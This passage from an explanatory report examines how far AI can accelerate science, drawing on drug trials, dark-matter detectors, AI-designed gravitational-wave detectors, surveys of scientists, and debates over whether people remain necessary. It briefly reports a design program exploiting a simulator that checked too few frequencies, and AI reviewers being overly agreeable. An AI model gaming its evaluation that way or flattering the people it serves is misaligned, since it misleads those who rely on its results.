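The middle row is based on Insilico's claim that rentosertib took 30 months from the search for a target to its first trial. This somewhat understates the time saved, because the 5.5 years, unlike the 30 months, don't include finding the target. Even so, a company with a perfect AI chemist and ordinary trials would fall far short of the tenfold acceleration Amodei predicts for biology.

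Some of the time saved before trials comes from better-organised laboratories. Blekhman describes a start-up, Capable, which says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its platform designs drugs. The company built its own animal facility, got approval for its protocols in advance and kept veterinarians on standby.

### More drugs from the same number of trials

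AI could help more by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail. If drugs entering Phase 1 had a 15.8% chance of approval instead of 7.9%, the same number of Phase 1 trials would produce twice as many medicines, though no trial would be any shorter. Ghareeb and colleagues note that the FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year. Doubling the success rate would raise that to about 100, but the first of the extra drugs would take around ten years to get through trials.

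The gain in approvals per trial depends on which stage of drug development AI improves. Suppose each drug has one trial per phase, and AI doubles the success rate in Phase 2 only. Out of 100 drugs, 30 would reach Phase 3 instead of 15, and Phase 3 trials are the most expensive. Companies would run about 12 trials per approved drug instead of 21, a 1.8-fold increase in approvals per trial. Rejecting bad candidates before Phase 1 would help more, because companies would run fewer trials that were going to fail.

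There is good evidence that choosing better targets helps drugs succeed, but it comes from genetics, not AI. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel et al., 2024) found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when human genetic evidence linked their target to the disease. Companies can already look up much of this evidence, so AI would have to find links that people have missed or explain ones they don't understand.

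### Whether trials themselves could be shorter

A better target can also shorten a trial if it leads to a drug with a larger effect. In the macular degeneration example, a trial of a drug that slowed the damage by 40% instead of 20% would need only 113 patients. Recruitment would take less than six months and the trial about a year and a half. Imatinib, a leukaemia drug aimed at the abnormal protein that drives the disease, entered its first trial in June 1998 and received US approval in May 2001. Few diseases have a single cause that a drug can block as effectively, and it isn't clear how many more such causes AI will find.

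Imatinib was also approved quickly because the FDA accepted changes in patients' blood and bone marrow as evidence, without waiting to see how long the patients lived. Such measures, called surrogates, stand in for the outcome patients care about and can save years. Trials of HIV drugs measure the amount of virus in the blood, because decades of research have shown that lowering it keeps people healthy.

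Surrogates can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming this would prevent deaths. A trial later found that patients who took either of two of these drugs died more often than those on placebo.

The same problem affects the disease Robin worked on. In two Phase 3 trials, 1,258 patients with advanced dry macular degeneration received either the drug pegcetacoplan or a sham treatment for two years. The drug slowed the growth of dead patches in the retina, and the FDA approved it in 2023. European regulators refused it the following year because they saw no meaningful benefit in patients' daily lives. AI might find a measure that predicts sight loss better than the size of the patches, but to check it, researchers would have to follow patients until some lost their sight.

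Running trials in parallel saves time mainly by making better use of patients. Five separate trials with 225 people in each group need 2,250 patients, while one trial that compares five drugs with a shared placebo group needs 1,350. At 20 patients a month, this cuts recruitment from more than nine years to less than six. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested several Covid-19 treatments together and showed within 100 days of starting that the cheap steroid dexamethasone saved lives.

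In February 2020, researchers at the company BenevolentAI used an AI system to suggest baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for Covid-19. The FDA authorised it for emergency use that November, after a trial with 1,033 patients. Like ripasudil, baricitinib was an existing drug with a known safety record. But baricitinib could be tested quickly because hospitals were full of Covid-19 patients, who usually recovered or died within weeks. Ripasudil's developers would have to wait a year or more to see whether it worked, however many trials they ran at once.

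Simulated patients have replaced some experiments, though not yet trials in people. In 2008, the FDA accepted a computer model of type 1 diabetes in place of animal tests for the software that controls automatic insulin pumps. The model's builders had good data because physiologists had measured in great detail how glucose and insulin interact. Researchers simulating dry macular degeneration would have to assume an answer to the question raised by Robin's work, whether the disease slows when retinal cells swallow more debris.

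A more modest method combines predictions with real patients. A model trained on records from earlier trials predicts how each participant would do on placebo, and statisticians use the predictions to remove some of the variation between patients. In 2022, the European Medicines Agency endorsed a version developed by the company Unlearn. If the predictions correlate with the real outcomes at r, the number of patients needed falls by a fraction r². With a correlation of 0.5, the macular degeneration trial would need 338 patients instead of 450. Each patient would still have to spend a year in the trial, so its length would fall only from 34.5 months to about 29.

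## The search for dark matter, where answers wait for an instrument

Physicists looking for dark matter can't predict even roughly when they will get an answer, as the organisers of a clinical trial can, and they don't know whether the particle they are looking for exists. Dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe, according to SLAC's *LZ sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026), but physicists have so far detected it only through its gravity, for example in the motions of stars and galaxies.

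Many physicists suspect that dark matter consists of weakly interacting massive particles, or WIMPs. Each would weigh from about one to a few thousand times as much as a proton and would almost never collide with ordinary matter. If WIMPs exist, huge numbers pass through the Earth all the time, and a sensitive enough detector should occasionally record one hitting an atom.

### How a xenon detector works

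The XENONnT experiment, under a mountain at Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory, monitors 5.9 tonnes of liquid xenon in a cylinder about 1.3 metres wide and 1.5 metres deep. The rock above blocks most cosmic rays. When a particle hits a xenon atom, the collision produces a flash of light and knocks some electrons loose. An electric field pulls the electrons to the surface, where a stronger field draws them into xenon gas and produces a second flash. An array of 494 sensors records both flashes.

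The delay between the flashes gives the depth of the collision, and the pattern of the second flash gives its horizontal position. The sizes of the flashes show how much energy the collision released and whether it involved an atom's electrons or its nucleus. Most radioactivity disturbs the electrons, while a WIMP would hit the nucleus, making the second flash smaller relative to the first. Neutrons also hit nuclei, so the detector sits in a 700-tonne water tank whose sensors catch about 55% of the neutrons that could be mistaken for WIMPs.

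The xenon must also be extremely pure. Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025) report in *WIMP Dark Matter Search using a 3.1 Tonne-Year Exposure* that the team accidentally let in some undistilled xenon before the second run. This raised the level of krypton, part of which is radioactive, about 60-fold, and the team spent a month distilling it out. In the part of the run that included the clean-up, the detector recorded four times as many events per tonne-year (one tonne of xenon observed for one year) as it did later. Scientific American likewise describes dark-matter detectors as always needing "elbow grease".

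The team fixed its analysis of the second run before looking at the data where WIMPs were most likely to appear, so that it couldn't adjust the analysis to create or remove a signal. Over both runs, XENONnT recorded 957 events in the search range. The team had expected 962 from ordinary sources and found no significant sign of WIMPs.

### What physicists learn from finding nothing

Suppose a detector runs for 5 tonne-years, has no background (ordinary events that could pass for WIMPs) and records nothing. WIMPs might still exist, but they can't be hitting the xenon very often. If they would cause N events on average in that time, the probability of recording none is

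P(0) = e^(−N)

The chance of detecting no events is 37% if the expected number, N, is 1, but only 10% if N is 2.3. Physicists therefore set the 90% upper limit at 2.3 events, or 0.46 per tonne-year. The true rate could be anything from zero to that limit.

To halve the limit, the physicists need 10 tonne-years without an event. They need more if there is a background. If ordinary radioactivity causes 20 similar events per tonne-year, the detector should record about 100 in 5 tonne-years, but chance will typically move the total up or down by about 10 (the square root of 100). A signal of 10 events, or 2 per tonne-year, could easily go unnoticed. In 20 tonne-years, the background is 400, give or take 20, so a signal of 20 events, or 1 per tonne-year, could go unnoticed. With this background, halving the limit takes four times the exposure instead of twice.

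| Exposure (tonne-years) | Upper limit with no background (events per tonne-year) | Signal that chance could hide, with 20 background events per tonne-year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.46 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 1.0 |
| 80 | 0.03 | 0.5 |

XENONnT's second run nearly tripled its total exposure, from 1.09 to 3.1 tonne-years. Its sensitivity improved by a factor of up to 1.8, close to the 1.7 expected if sensitivity grows with the square root of exposure, although the background also changed between runs.

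Physicists usually convert the limit into a cross-section, the effective target area that a proton or neutron presents to a WIMP. To do this, they must assume how much dark matter is near the Earth and how fast it moves. XENONnT's strictest limit is 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁷ square centimetres, for a WIMP about 30 times as heavy as a proton. For very heavy WIMPs, the limit weakens in proportion to their mass, because the same total mass of dark matter would contain fewer particles.

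LUX-ZEPLIN (LZ), a similar detector in South Dakota, holds 10 tonnes of xenon. *Construction and Science of SURF* (2026) reports that the search uses the inner 5.5 tonnes. In 2024, after 4.2 tonne-years, LZ reported a limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ square centimetres for a WIMP about 40 times as heavy as a proton. This is nearly eight times stricter than XENONnT's best, partly because of chance fluctuations in the background.

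These results rule out WIMPs that collide with nuclei in the simplest way and more often than the limits allow. WIMPs that interact more weakly or in some other way could still exist, and dark matter might not consist of WIMPs at all.

### A single event from June 2023

On September 1, 2026, the LZ team announced an event that it could not easily explain. Telescoper (2026) points out in *Has LZ seen a WIMP?* that the detector had recorded it on June 16, 2023. The team had already searched the same data for the simplest WIMP collisions. This time it looked for more energetic ones and found a single event of about 248 kiloelectronvolts in 2.84 tonne-years.

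SciTechDaily's *Scientists Detect a Mysterious Signal That Could Be Dark Matter* reports about a 0.5% chance that known backgrounds would produce such a result. Particle physicists don't normally claim a discovery until that chance is below one in a million, and the LZ collaboration has not claimed one.

The 0.5% is also not the probability that the event was ordinary. Suppose that before the announcement a physicist thought there was a 1% chance that WIMPs of the right kind exist, and a 50% chance that LZ would record one if they do. She should now think the chance that they exist is about 50%. If she had started at 0.1%, she should now be at about 9%. The calculation also leaves out any background that nobody has thought of, much as the odds on the double-yolked eggs left out the packers.

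Theorists quickly produced explanations. *Inferring dark matter masses and interactions from high recoil energy events* (2026) cites at least 13 other papers from the same month, with proposals including fast-moving dark matter and disappearing neutrons. In October, *The Electron-Recoil Response Tail and the LZ High-Energy Event Background* (2026) considered whether the event could have an ordinary cause. Theory can narrow the possibilities, because the event's high energy is hard to reconcile with the simplest kind of collision. But *Dark Matter at the Kinematic Edge* (2026), which builds models that could explain the event, states that it is not evidence for dark matter. In November, the review *Hunting dark matter* (2026) still listed the event as needing further investigation.

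More data would help most, and some may already exist. A separate LZ search for light particles, *Searches for Light Dark Matter and Evidence of Coherent Elastic Neutrino-Nucleus Scattering* (2026), used 5.7 tonne-years of data collected up to April 2025, about twice as much as the high-energy search. If WIMPs cause one such event every 2.84 tonne-years on average, there is still a 36% chance that the extra data contain none. LZ would need about 6.5 further tonne-years for a 90% chance of at least one more event.

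### How much better software could help

An AI that analysed data faster might have found the June event years earlier. XENONnT's second run lasted about 15 months, and the results came out 18 months after it ended. Instant analysis would have more than halved the time from the start of the run to the result. It would not have sped up data collection, because the detector can keep running while the team analyses earlier data.

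Machine learning already helps separate possible signals from background. XENONnT uses neural networks to locate collisions and another learned model to reject pairs of flashes that came from unrelated events. Its analysis used only the inner 4 of its 5.9 tonnes of xenon, where there is less background from the walls, and kept at most 71% to 77% of the collisions a WIMP would cause there. A perfect program that used all the xenon and missed no collisions would have roughly doubled the useful exposure. It could also have removed the background, but even then the limit could not have fallen below 2.3 events divided by the exposure.

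Even that program is probably impossible, because a neutrino can hit a xenon nucleus in much the same way as a WIMP. LZ has already detected neutrinos from the Sun this way in its search for light particles, and more sensitive searches will record more. To tell the two apart statistically, physicists need to compare the energies of many events.

Some background signals are easier to remove from the detector than from the data. In DEAP-3600, a Canadian detector filled with liquid argon, a few specks of radioactive dust produce most of the background and limit the search, according to *Dark Matter Search with the DEAP-3600 Detector* (2026).

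### Detectors designed by AI

AI might also design better instruments. The most detailed example is a search for better detectors of gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time. The LIGO observatory detects them by comparing laser light from two arms, each four kilometres long. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a program called Urania that looked for better arrangements of the lasers and mirrors. There are more than 100 million ways to arrange just ten mirrors and beam splitters, so Urania could not simulate them all.

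The program started from a large grid of mirrors and beam splitters. Making a mirror fully transparent has the same effect as removing it, so the program could turn one layout into another by gradually changing the settings. It ran about a thousand searches in parallel, concentrated on the most promising designs, and removed parts that made no difference. This took about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

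Urania found more than 50 designs that outperformed Voyager, a planned upgrade to LIGO, even after Krenn and colleagues had optimised Voyager's own settings. The best design for studying the aftermath of neutron-star collisions was 4.1 times as sensitive on average. It could detect these events 4.1 times as far away and, because it would cover a larger volume of space, might record about 69 times as many. For exploding stars, sensitivity improved by a factor of 1.6 on average, enough to record about 3.8 times as many.

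These gains exist only in simulations. The main comparisons left out thermal noise, which turned out to be unacceptably high in some of the simplified designs. The researchers reduced it by requiring longer gaps between mirrors, but some of the benefits still depend on better mirror coatings. When the simulation checked too few frequencies, Urania exploited this by producing designs that were extremely sensitive at exactly those frequencies.

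Krenn and Champion (2026) say in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* that laboratories have carried out many experiments designed by Krenn's programs. They don't claim that anyone has built one of the gravitational-wave detectors.

Krenn and colleagues think the method could work for dark-matter detectors if there are many possible designs, a clear measure of success, and a fast simulator that researchers can trust. The last condition may be the hardest to meet. The XENONnT team tested the detector's materials for radioactivity before building it, but later data suggested that one metal flange was much more radioactive than the tests had indicated. A simulation based on those tests would have contained the same error.

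### What no design or analysis can avoid

With no background, physicists would need 50 tonne-years of data to set a limit ten times stricter than the one from 5 tonne-years, which would take LZ's inner 5.5 tonnes of xenon about nine years of continuous running. If background dominates, they would need 500 tonne-years, or about 91 years. A detector ten times as large would take a tenth as long in either case, but somebody would have to collect the xenon, which makes up less than one ten-millionth of the air, and keep it clean.

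If a detector is too small, its operators may know in advance that it won't find anything. *Study of the response of a large volume TPC prototype* (2025) reports this about a gas-filled detector at Gran Sasso, whose data the researchers used to practise setting limits. If WIMPs don't exist, no detector will find one, however large it is or however well an AI designs it.

### Whether better theory could shorten the search

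A more optimistic view is that physicists are waiting mainly because they don't know where to look, and that a better theorist could tell them. In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate the position of an unknown planet that was pulling on it, and Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that position on the first night he searched. Galileo had recorded Neptune more than 230 years earlier but had mistaken it for a star.

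Theorists are trying to get more from dark-matter data too. A light WIMP would barely move a xenon nucleus, but the jolt might occasionally shake loose an electron, which is easier to detect. *Probing Dark Matter via the Migdal Effect in LUX-ZEPLIN Data* (2026) uses this effect to estimate what LZ's 4.2 tonne-years of data could exclude for particles as light as a tenth of a proton's mass. The estimate uses LZ's expected background, not the events it recorded. The calculation gives no limit for particles too light to produce this signal within the range studied.

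Le Verrier's next prediction shows the danger of relying on theory. He explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another unseen planet, later called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades without success, until Einstein's theory explained the orbit without it. Le Verrier had used much the same reasoning to predict Neptune, and astronomers needed observations to learn which prediction was correct.

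A correct theory may also go unconfirmed until someone builds the right instrument. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them directly in 2015. A very capable AI could probably have shortened that gap, perhaps by working out how to make a laser before people did in 1960. Somebody would still have had to build the laser, the mirrors and the detector's four-kilometre arms.

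## What scientists report, and which tasks stay with people

Famous proofs and robotic laboratories don't show how much AI has changed an ordinary scientist's week. In September 2026, Google, Google DeepMind and FutureTech, a research group at MIT, published a study that tried to measure this. Codreanu, Imas, Mateos-Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, used three sources:

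- about 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini models
- an inventory of 2,690 specialised scientific models, such as AlphaFold
- a survey of 637 working scientists in the United States and Britain.

Most people who use Gemini aren't doing research, so the team removed personal and educational use, kept only the occupations where most research happens, and then used another program to pick out the scientific work. Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026) reports that about 360,000 conversations remained, or 2.4% of the total, and that the most common use was analysing and modelling data. Srugim's *מחקר של גוגל* reports that the interactions came from two weeks in April and excluded Google's business products, so the data may not include researchers whose employers pay for those.

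The survey provides most of the evidence about what AI has changed. This table combines figures from Sina and from Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

| What the scientists reported | Share |
|---|---|
| They use AI every day | 47% |
| AI saves them time | About 75% |
| Their main bottleneck has moved to a later stage of research | 44% |
| Their backlog of untested hypotheses has grown | 41% |
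| AI encourages them to choose safer projects | Nearly half |
| Physical experiments and data collection are their main constraint | 24% |

### How much the seven hours are worth

The scientists estimated that they saved an average of about 6.9 hours a week. Someone who now does 45 hours of work in 38.1 hours is 1.18 times as fast as before. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it checking what the AI produced, and 46% spend more than a quarter. A scientist who spends a quarter of the 6.9 hours checking has 5.2 hours left.

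Sina reports that scientists put about a fifth of the saved time, or 1.4 hours a week, into experiments and data collection. In many fields they already spent nearly eight hours a week on this work, so their time for it has grown by roughly 17%. If AI has increased the supply of hypotheses by more than that, the backlog of untested hypotheses will grow even though scientists are doing more experiments.

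People often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, and the scientists may well be right that the tools save them time, but nobody timed their work to check.

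The survey also recruited people through online panels, which Hall notes may have attracted frequent AI users. Only 7% of the sample rarely or never used AI. By comparison, Aiken (2026) cites a 2025 survey of researchers worldwide in which 58% used AI tools in their work. That share was up from 37% a year earlier, so growth in AI use could explain some of the difference between the surveys.

Fifteen of the study's 18 authors list Google or Google DeepMind as an affiliation, and Google sells Gemini. This is a good reason to be cautious about the time savings, but a weaker reason to doubt the figures on checking, which do little to promote the product. It is less clear whether the backlog makes AI look good or bad. It is bad news for anyone expecting quick discoveries, but it also suggests that the delay comes from laboratories rather than AI.

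Data from a rival company are broadly similar. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more expertise. UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas* reports that about 45% of the 251 scientists surveyed had to spend time checking or correcting answers. It also reports that 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, which isn't surprising because these scientists had applied for free access to OpenAI's best models.

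### What a backlog means

A backlog of untested ideas doesn't by itself show progress, since a chatbot can produce fifty hypotheses in minutes. In Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), Codreanu says the study didn't measure the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. A laboratory that lost some funding might also report a growing backlog, whether or not it used AI.

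Sina gives the example of a research group that has ten promising ideas a month and can test eight. If AI raises the number of ideas to 100 and the number of tests to ten, the group gets only a quarter more results. But it could still make many more discoveries if it tested better ideas. If one idea in ten is right, testing ten at random would produce one success on average. If an AI could pick ideas with a 30% chance of being right, ten tests would produce three.

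There is a little evidence that AI can do this. In the liver-scarring experiment described earlier, two of the three drugs Co-Scientist recommended worked. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) adds that Gary Peltz, the Stanford scientist who led the work, had picked two drugs himself after reviewing the literature, and neither helped. Five drugs are far too few to show that the AI chooses better than Peltz. At Chalmers, five of the seven hypotheses that the software rated worth testing failed.

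### Five tasks that people still do

*Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?*, a 2026 essay in The Transmitter, lists five tasks that people will keep for now and a condition under which each would pass to AI. The table compares these tasks with what people did in the cases above.

| Task | People do it until | Mathematics | Machine learning | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
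| Direction | AI knows better than people which questions people want answered | People chose most of the problems | People chose the research area | People chose the organism, the disease or the kind of material |
| Conceptual refinement | AI is better at turning vague ideas into precise ones | People checked that formal statements matched the problems | People defined the scores | People decided what the instruments should measure |
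| Experiments | Robots are better at physical work | None needed | Computers ran them | Robots ran standard tests, and people did the rest |
| Validation | Readers trust AI more than people to separate truth from hype | Lean checked many proofs, and people checked the others | Human experts rejected the agents' papers | Outside chemists disputed the A-Lab's new materials |
| Filtration | Readers trust AI more than people to tell them what to read | People are still reading the October manuscripts | People picked the best ideas and drafts | People judged which findings mattered |

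Conceptual refinement is the least familiar of these tasks. A neuroscientist might ask whether the activity of two brain areas is correlated. "Activity" and "correlated" each have several definitions, and the answer may depend on which ones she uses. She often chooses them only after looking at data. The machine-learning agents were weakest at this, and did well only when somebody had already turned the goal into a score. The A-Lab dispute was also partly about how chemists should decide when two versions of a compound count as the same material.

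AI already does more to set research direction than the table suggests. Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring research directions often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate. Once they were working on a specific question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. A scientist who picks one of ten AI suggestions still makes the choice, but only from the options the AI generated.

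The conditions for validation and filtration depend on what readers believe, rather than on what machines can do, as those for conceptual refinement and experiments do, so they could be met too early or too late. Readers might trust an AI reviewer because it writes confidently, or refuse to trust one that makes fewer mistakes than people. Mathematicians have good reason to trust the Lean kernel, because they know exactly what it checks and can confirm its results with a second checker, but nobody has anything comparable for a paper on brain recordings.

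An essay in The Transmitter warns that thousands of agents searching the same data would find many effects that aren't there. If 1,000 agents each analysed a set of brain recordings in a different way, looking for an effect that doesn't exist, about 50 would report finding it by the usual 5% standard. The essay proposes keeping some data private, as the organisers of machine-learning competitions do. Only two or three of the 50 claims would pass a test on new recordings. A computer can run this test without a human scientist, but somebody has to collect the extra recordings.

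Codreanu tells Gamble that even very good models will need humans to validate their results, at least in the short and medium term, because clinical testing, replication and expert judgement are at the core of the scientific method. But of these three, only expert judgement clearly requires people. Clinical testing and replication require more observations, and a machine could in principle make many of them.

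### Whether understanding has to be human

Beyond these reasons why people are needed for now, some writers argue that people are necessary in principle, whatever machines can do. One basis for this view is Georgescu's distinction between discovery and understanding. If science aims at understanding as well as correct answers, it would fail if machines made many discoveries that nobody understood.

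The argument is convincing for questions that people ask out of curiosity. Someone who wants to know why the universe contains dark matter won't be satisfied to hear that a computer has the answer. The argument is less convincing for medicine. Patients benefited from aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

Even where understanding is the goal, people may not have to make the discoveries. Most biologists understand evolution without having repeated Darwin's voyage. Georgescu thinks scientists have to engage with the work themselves, and people do often learn more from solving a problem than from reading the answer. But a student can solve a problem that somebody else has already solved. The argument therefore supports a future in which many people study science, but gives less reason to expect that any of them would do original research.

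Alex Davies, who leads work on AI for mathematics at Google DeepMind, can imagine a world where machines make the discoveries and mathematicians try to understand them and decide which questions to pursue next (quoted by Google DeepMind). Krenn and Champion compare this prospect to a one-page story by Ted Chiang from 2000, in which genetically modified people have overtaken ordinary scientists, who spend their careers interpreting the results.

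Krenn and his colleagues spent half a year analysing gravitational-wave detectors that their program had designed. They could calculate that the designs would work, but they could not find the underlying idea. To keep such cases from becoming common, Krenn and Champion propose building a "Teacher AI" that would explain discoveries with diagrams, examples and exercises, and answer questions. They add that nobody has seriously tried to build one, and they wonder what would motivate scientists who had become its students.

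### A definition without people in it

Krenn and Champion reject the assumption that understanding has to be human. They want to define understanding, curiosity, surprise and other aims of science in ways that apply equally to people and machines, and that a computer could measure and try to increase. They call this programme the philosophy of autonomous science.

Their account of understanding starts from one by the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, in which scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without doing exact calculations. For example, someone who understands gases knows, without tracking any molecules, that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure inside it. Meeting this requirement doesn't depend on having a human brain.

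The definition has already been useful in Krenn's own research. His group's programs had been designing quantum-physics experiments that took people weeks to understand. In 2021, the group introduced Theseus, a program that represents each experiment as a simple network and removes every part the experiment doesn't need. People could usually understand the results immediately. In one case, they saw why a design worked and extended the idea to more complicated quantum states without running another search.

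Curiosity has a definition of this kind too. Programmers can reward an agent for taking actions whose consequences it can't yet predict. Agents with this reward have learned to play many computer games without seeing the score. But noise also earns the reward. An agent can get stuck in front of a television that changes channels at random, because it will never learn to predict the next picture.

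Two measures of surprise help explain the problem. Shannon's surprisal measures how improbable an observation was, while Bayesian surprise measures how much it changes the observer's beliefs. A fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit, but the observer learns nothing from it, so its Bayesian surprise is zero. In the yeast test from earlier, the biologist thought both results equally likely, so each has a surprisal of 1 bit too. But either result would also move her from 50% to 90% confidence, which is a Bayesian surprise of 0.53 bits. A machine that looked for Bayesian surprise would therefore run the yeast test and ignore the coin.

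Choosing interesting questions is much harder to define. Krenn's group collected over 4,000 ratings of AI-generated ideas from more than 100 research group leaders, but Krenn and Champion say they still can't explain what makes an idea interesting. Their best test of whether a machine understands something is based on how well it can teach, and it takes too much work to use on a large scale.

The programme therefore hasn't produced a machine that understands or wonders, but it weakens the claim that these aims are human by definition. De Regt and Dieks's account leaves open who does the understanding, so anyone who insists it must be a person has to say why. Krenn and Champion themselves expect people to keep deciding the general direction of research and how to divide its resources, because these decisions also involve ethics and society's needs.

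### Borrowed concepts and data

The philosopher Alessandra Buccella argues that machines depend on people because they work with concepts and data that people supplied. The cases in the previous sections support this. AlphaFold learned from an archive of measurements made by people, and Adam reached a wrong conclusion about a gene because Adam's model, which people had built, could not represent the kind of regulation involved.

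But people inherit most of their concepts too. A biology student learns from teachers and textbooks and can later do research without them. If machines learned everything from people up to 2026 and could then continue without them, Buccella would be right about where the machines' abilities came from, but people would no longer be necessary.

Whether machines can continue research without people varies by field. In mathematics, a model can learn from proofs that it writes and a computer checks, so that part of its training doesn't need new human proofs. In closed-loop experiments, robots collect new data. Machines would also have to form new concepts when the old ones fail. That ability is harder to test because every language model has been trained on so much human science. In Rowstron and Chadha's simulated worlds, whose laws differ from Earth's, models found some of the laws but not all.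 So models can go somewhat beyond what they learned from human science, at least in simple worlds, but not yet reliably.

### Someone to answer for the result

David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute in London, is among those who think science is a shared practice, in which claims need a community that can question them and someone who takes responsibility for them. They would not count a machine's correct statement as a scientific result until it had both.

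Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* describes scientists as wanting good careers and the admiration of their colleagues as well as the truth. Peer review and competition for funding direct these private ambitions, imperfectly, toward adding to public knowledge. They work because scientists have something to lose. According to R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, a leading preprint site now imposes a one-year ban for submissions with invented references or other clear signs of unchecked AI output. The ban gives researchers a reason to check their references that AI systems don't have, since AI systems have no careers to protect.

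The owner of an AI scientist does have something to lose, however. A drug company is responsible for the safety of its medicines even though no employee understands every step of manufacturing. A company could answer for its AI scientist's papers in the same way, and pay for the mistakes. Leslie's argument is a good reason to have somebody responsible for each result, but an executive or an insurer could take that responsibility.

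### Whether more papers could slow science down

The career incentives that keep scientists honest also encourage them to publish a lot. In their 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI could make this worse. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while the available measures of scientific progress stayed flat or declined, which they call the production–progress paradox. If science is short of attention and careful checking, producing more papers won't speed up progress.

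More good work could lead to less progress. Suppose a field publishes 200 papers a year, 20 of them important. Each researcher has time to study 100 carefully and can't tell in advance which are important, so they will find ten important papers on average. If AI raises the total to 600 papers, 40 of them important, the field will have produced twice as many important papers, but a researcher who studies 100 at random will find only about seven.

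AI can also review papers. The Transmitter suggests that it may become more rigorous than human reviewers, because agents have time to check the data and code behind every claim. Sakana AI's reviewer for The AI Scientist gives some idea of what current systems might achieve. It accepted about half the papers that a conference had rejected, and its overall accuracy implies that it accepted about 82% of those the conference had accepted. The table applies those rates to the example, then shows the results for a hypothetical, much better reviewer that accepts 90% of the important papers and 10% of the others.

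| | Papers left to choose from | Important papers among them | Important papers people find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| AI writes papers | 600 | 40 | 7 |
| AI also reviews, at Sakana's rates | 313 | 33 | 10 |
| AI reviews much better | 92 | 36 | 36 |

With a reviewer like Sakana's, the field finds roughly as many important papers as before, compared with more than three times as many with the better reviewer. So the reply to Narayanan and Kapoor can succeed only if AI becomes much better at judging papers than Sakana's reviewer was. The example also relies on the conference's decisions being correct, but two human committees often disagree about the same paper.

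Reviewing may be hard to automate well if models are too agreeable. The title of *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), a study based on a survey and on experiments with reward models, suggests that this is a common complaint. But the AI reviewer in the NeurIPS experiment never recommended acceptance. Shared biases would be harder to fix than agreeableness. LaBRI's *The Industrialization of Research* asks who will catch errors when the systems that produce results and the systems that validate them have the same biases. Two copies of one model are not independent tests because they share the same flaws, as do two experiments that use the same mislabelled stock of yeast.

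There is some evidence that AI has already increased scientific output and narrowed its range. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (2024), later published in Nature, compared research that used AI with research that did not. According to Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken*, the study covered 41 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics was almost 5% smaller, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less.

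These are associations, so they could partly reflect which scientists take up AI and which topics have enough data for it. Most of the papers also predate language models, though the study's early data on the newer tools suggest the same pattern. Scientists in Google's survey gave a more mixed account. Over 60% said AI had helped them take on broader or more ambitious questions, according to Sina, but nearly half said it pushed them towards safer projects with plenty of data and clear ways to judge success.

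Persuasion concludes that AI brings more papers but fewer breakthroughs. The figures show a narrower range of topics, which doesn't establish that there are fewer breakthroughs. A field might also narrow for a good reason, such as a new method that makes one old problem solvable. Narayanan and Kapoor's historical evidence is also inconclusive. Progress might have slowed because the easy discoveries came first, and it might have slowed even more without the extra papers. They have identified a real danger, which the mathematicians facing 722 manuscripts will recognise, but nobody has yet shown that AI has slowed any field.

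### Results and legitimacy

People can be necessary to research for its results or for its legitimacy. They are needed for results if the answer would be wrong, or would never come, without them. They are needed for legitimacy if the answer would be just as good without them, but others would not accept it, or ought not to act on it, until a person had approved it.

Some people are needed to get results, such as the graduate student who frees a jammed rack at the A-Lab and the experts who saw that the machine-learning agents had drawn a huge conclusion from weak tests. Better machines could take over both jobs. Other roles stay with people partly for legitimacy, which better AI would not change. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires mathematicians to accept a proof before it pays a million dollars, and only the institute can change that rule. A national decision to spend more on malaria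 and less on dark matter also needs legitimacy. Musslick and colleagues argue for keeping people involved on similar grounds, because they want research questions to reflect what a society values.

Among the arguments for keeping people in research, Leslie's concern with responsibility is about legitimacy. Buccella's argument about data and concepts is about results, so it could stop being true. Validation involves both legitimacy and results. In a survey of 150 laboratory scientists by the software company Sapio, 81% said they would trust an AI's suggestions only if they could review the science behind them (Buntz, 2026, *Sapio survey finds 45% of scientists using unauthorized AI tools*). Today that review catches mistakes, but some scientists would probably still want it if AI stopped making mistakes that people could find.

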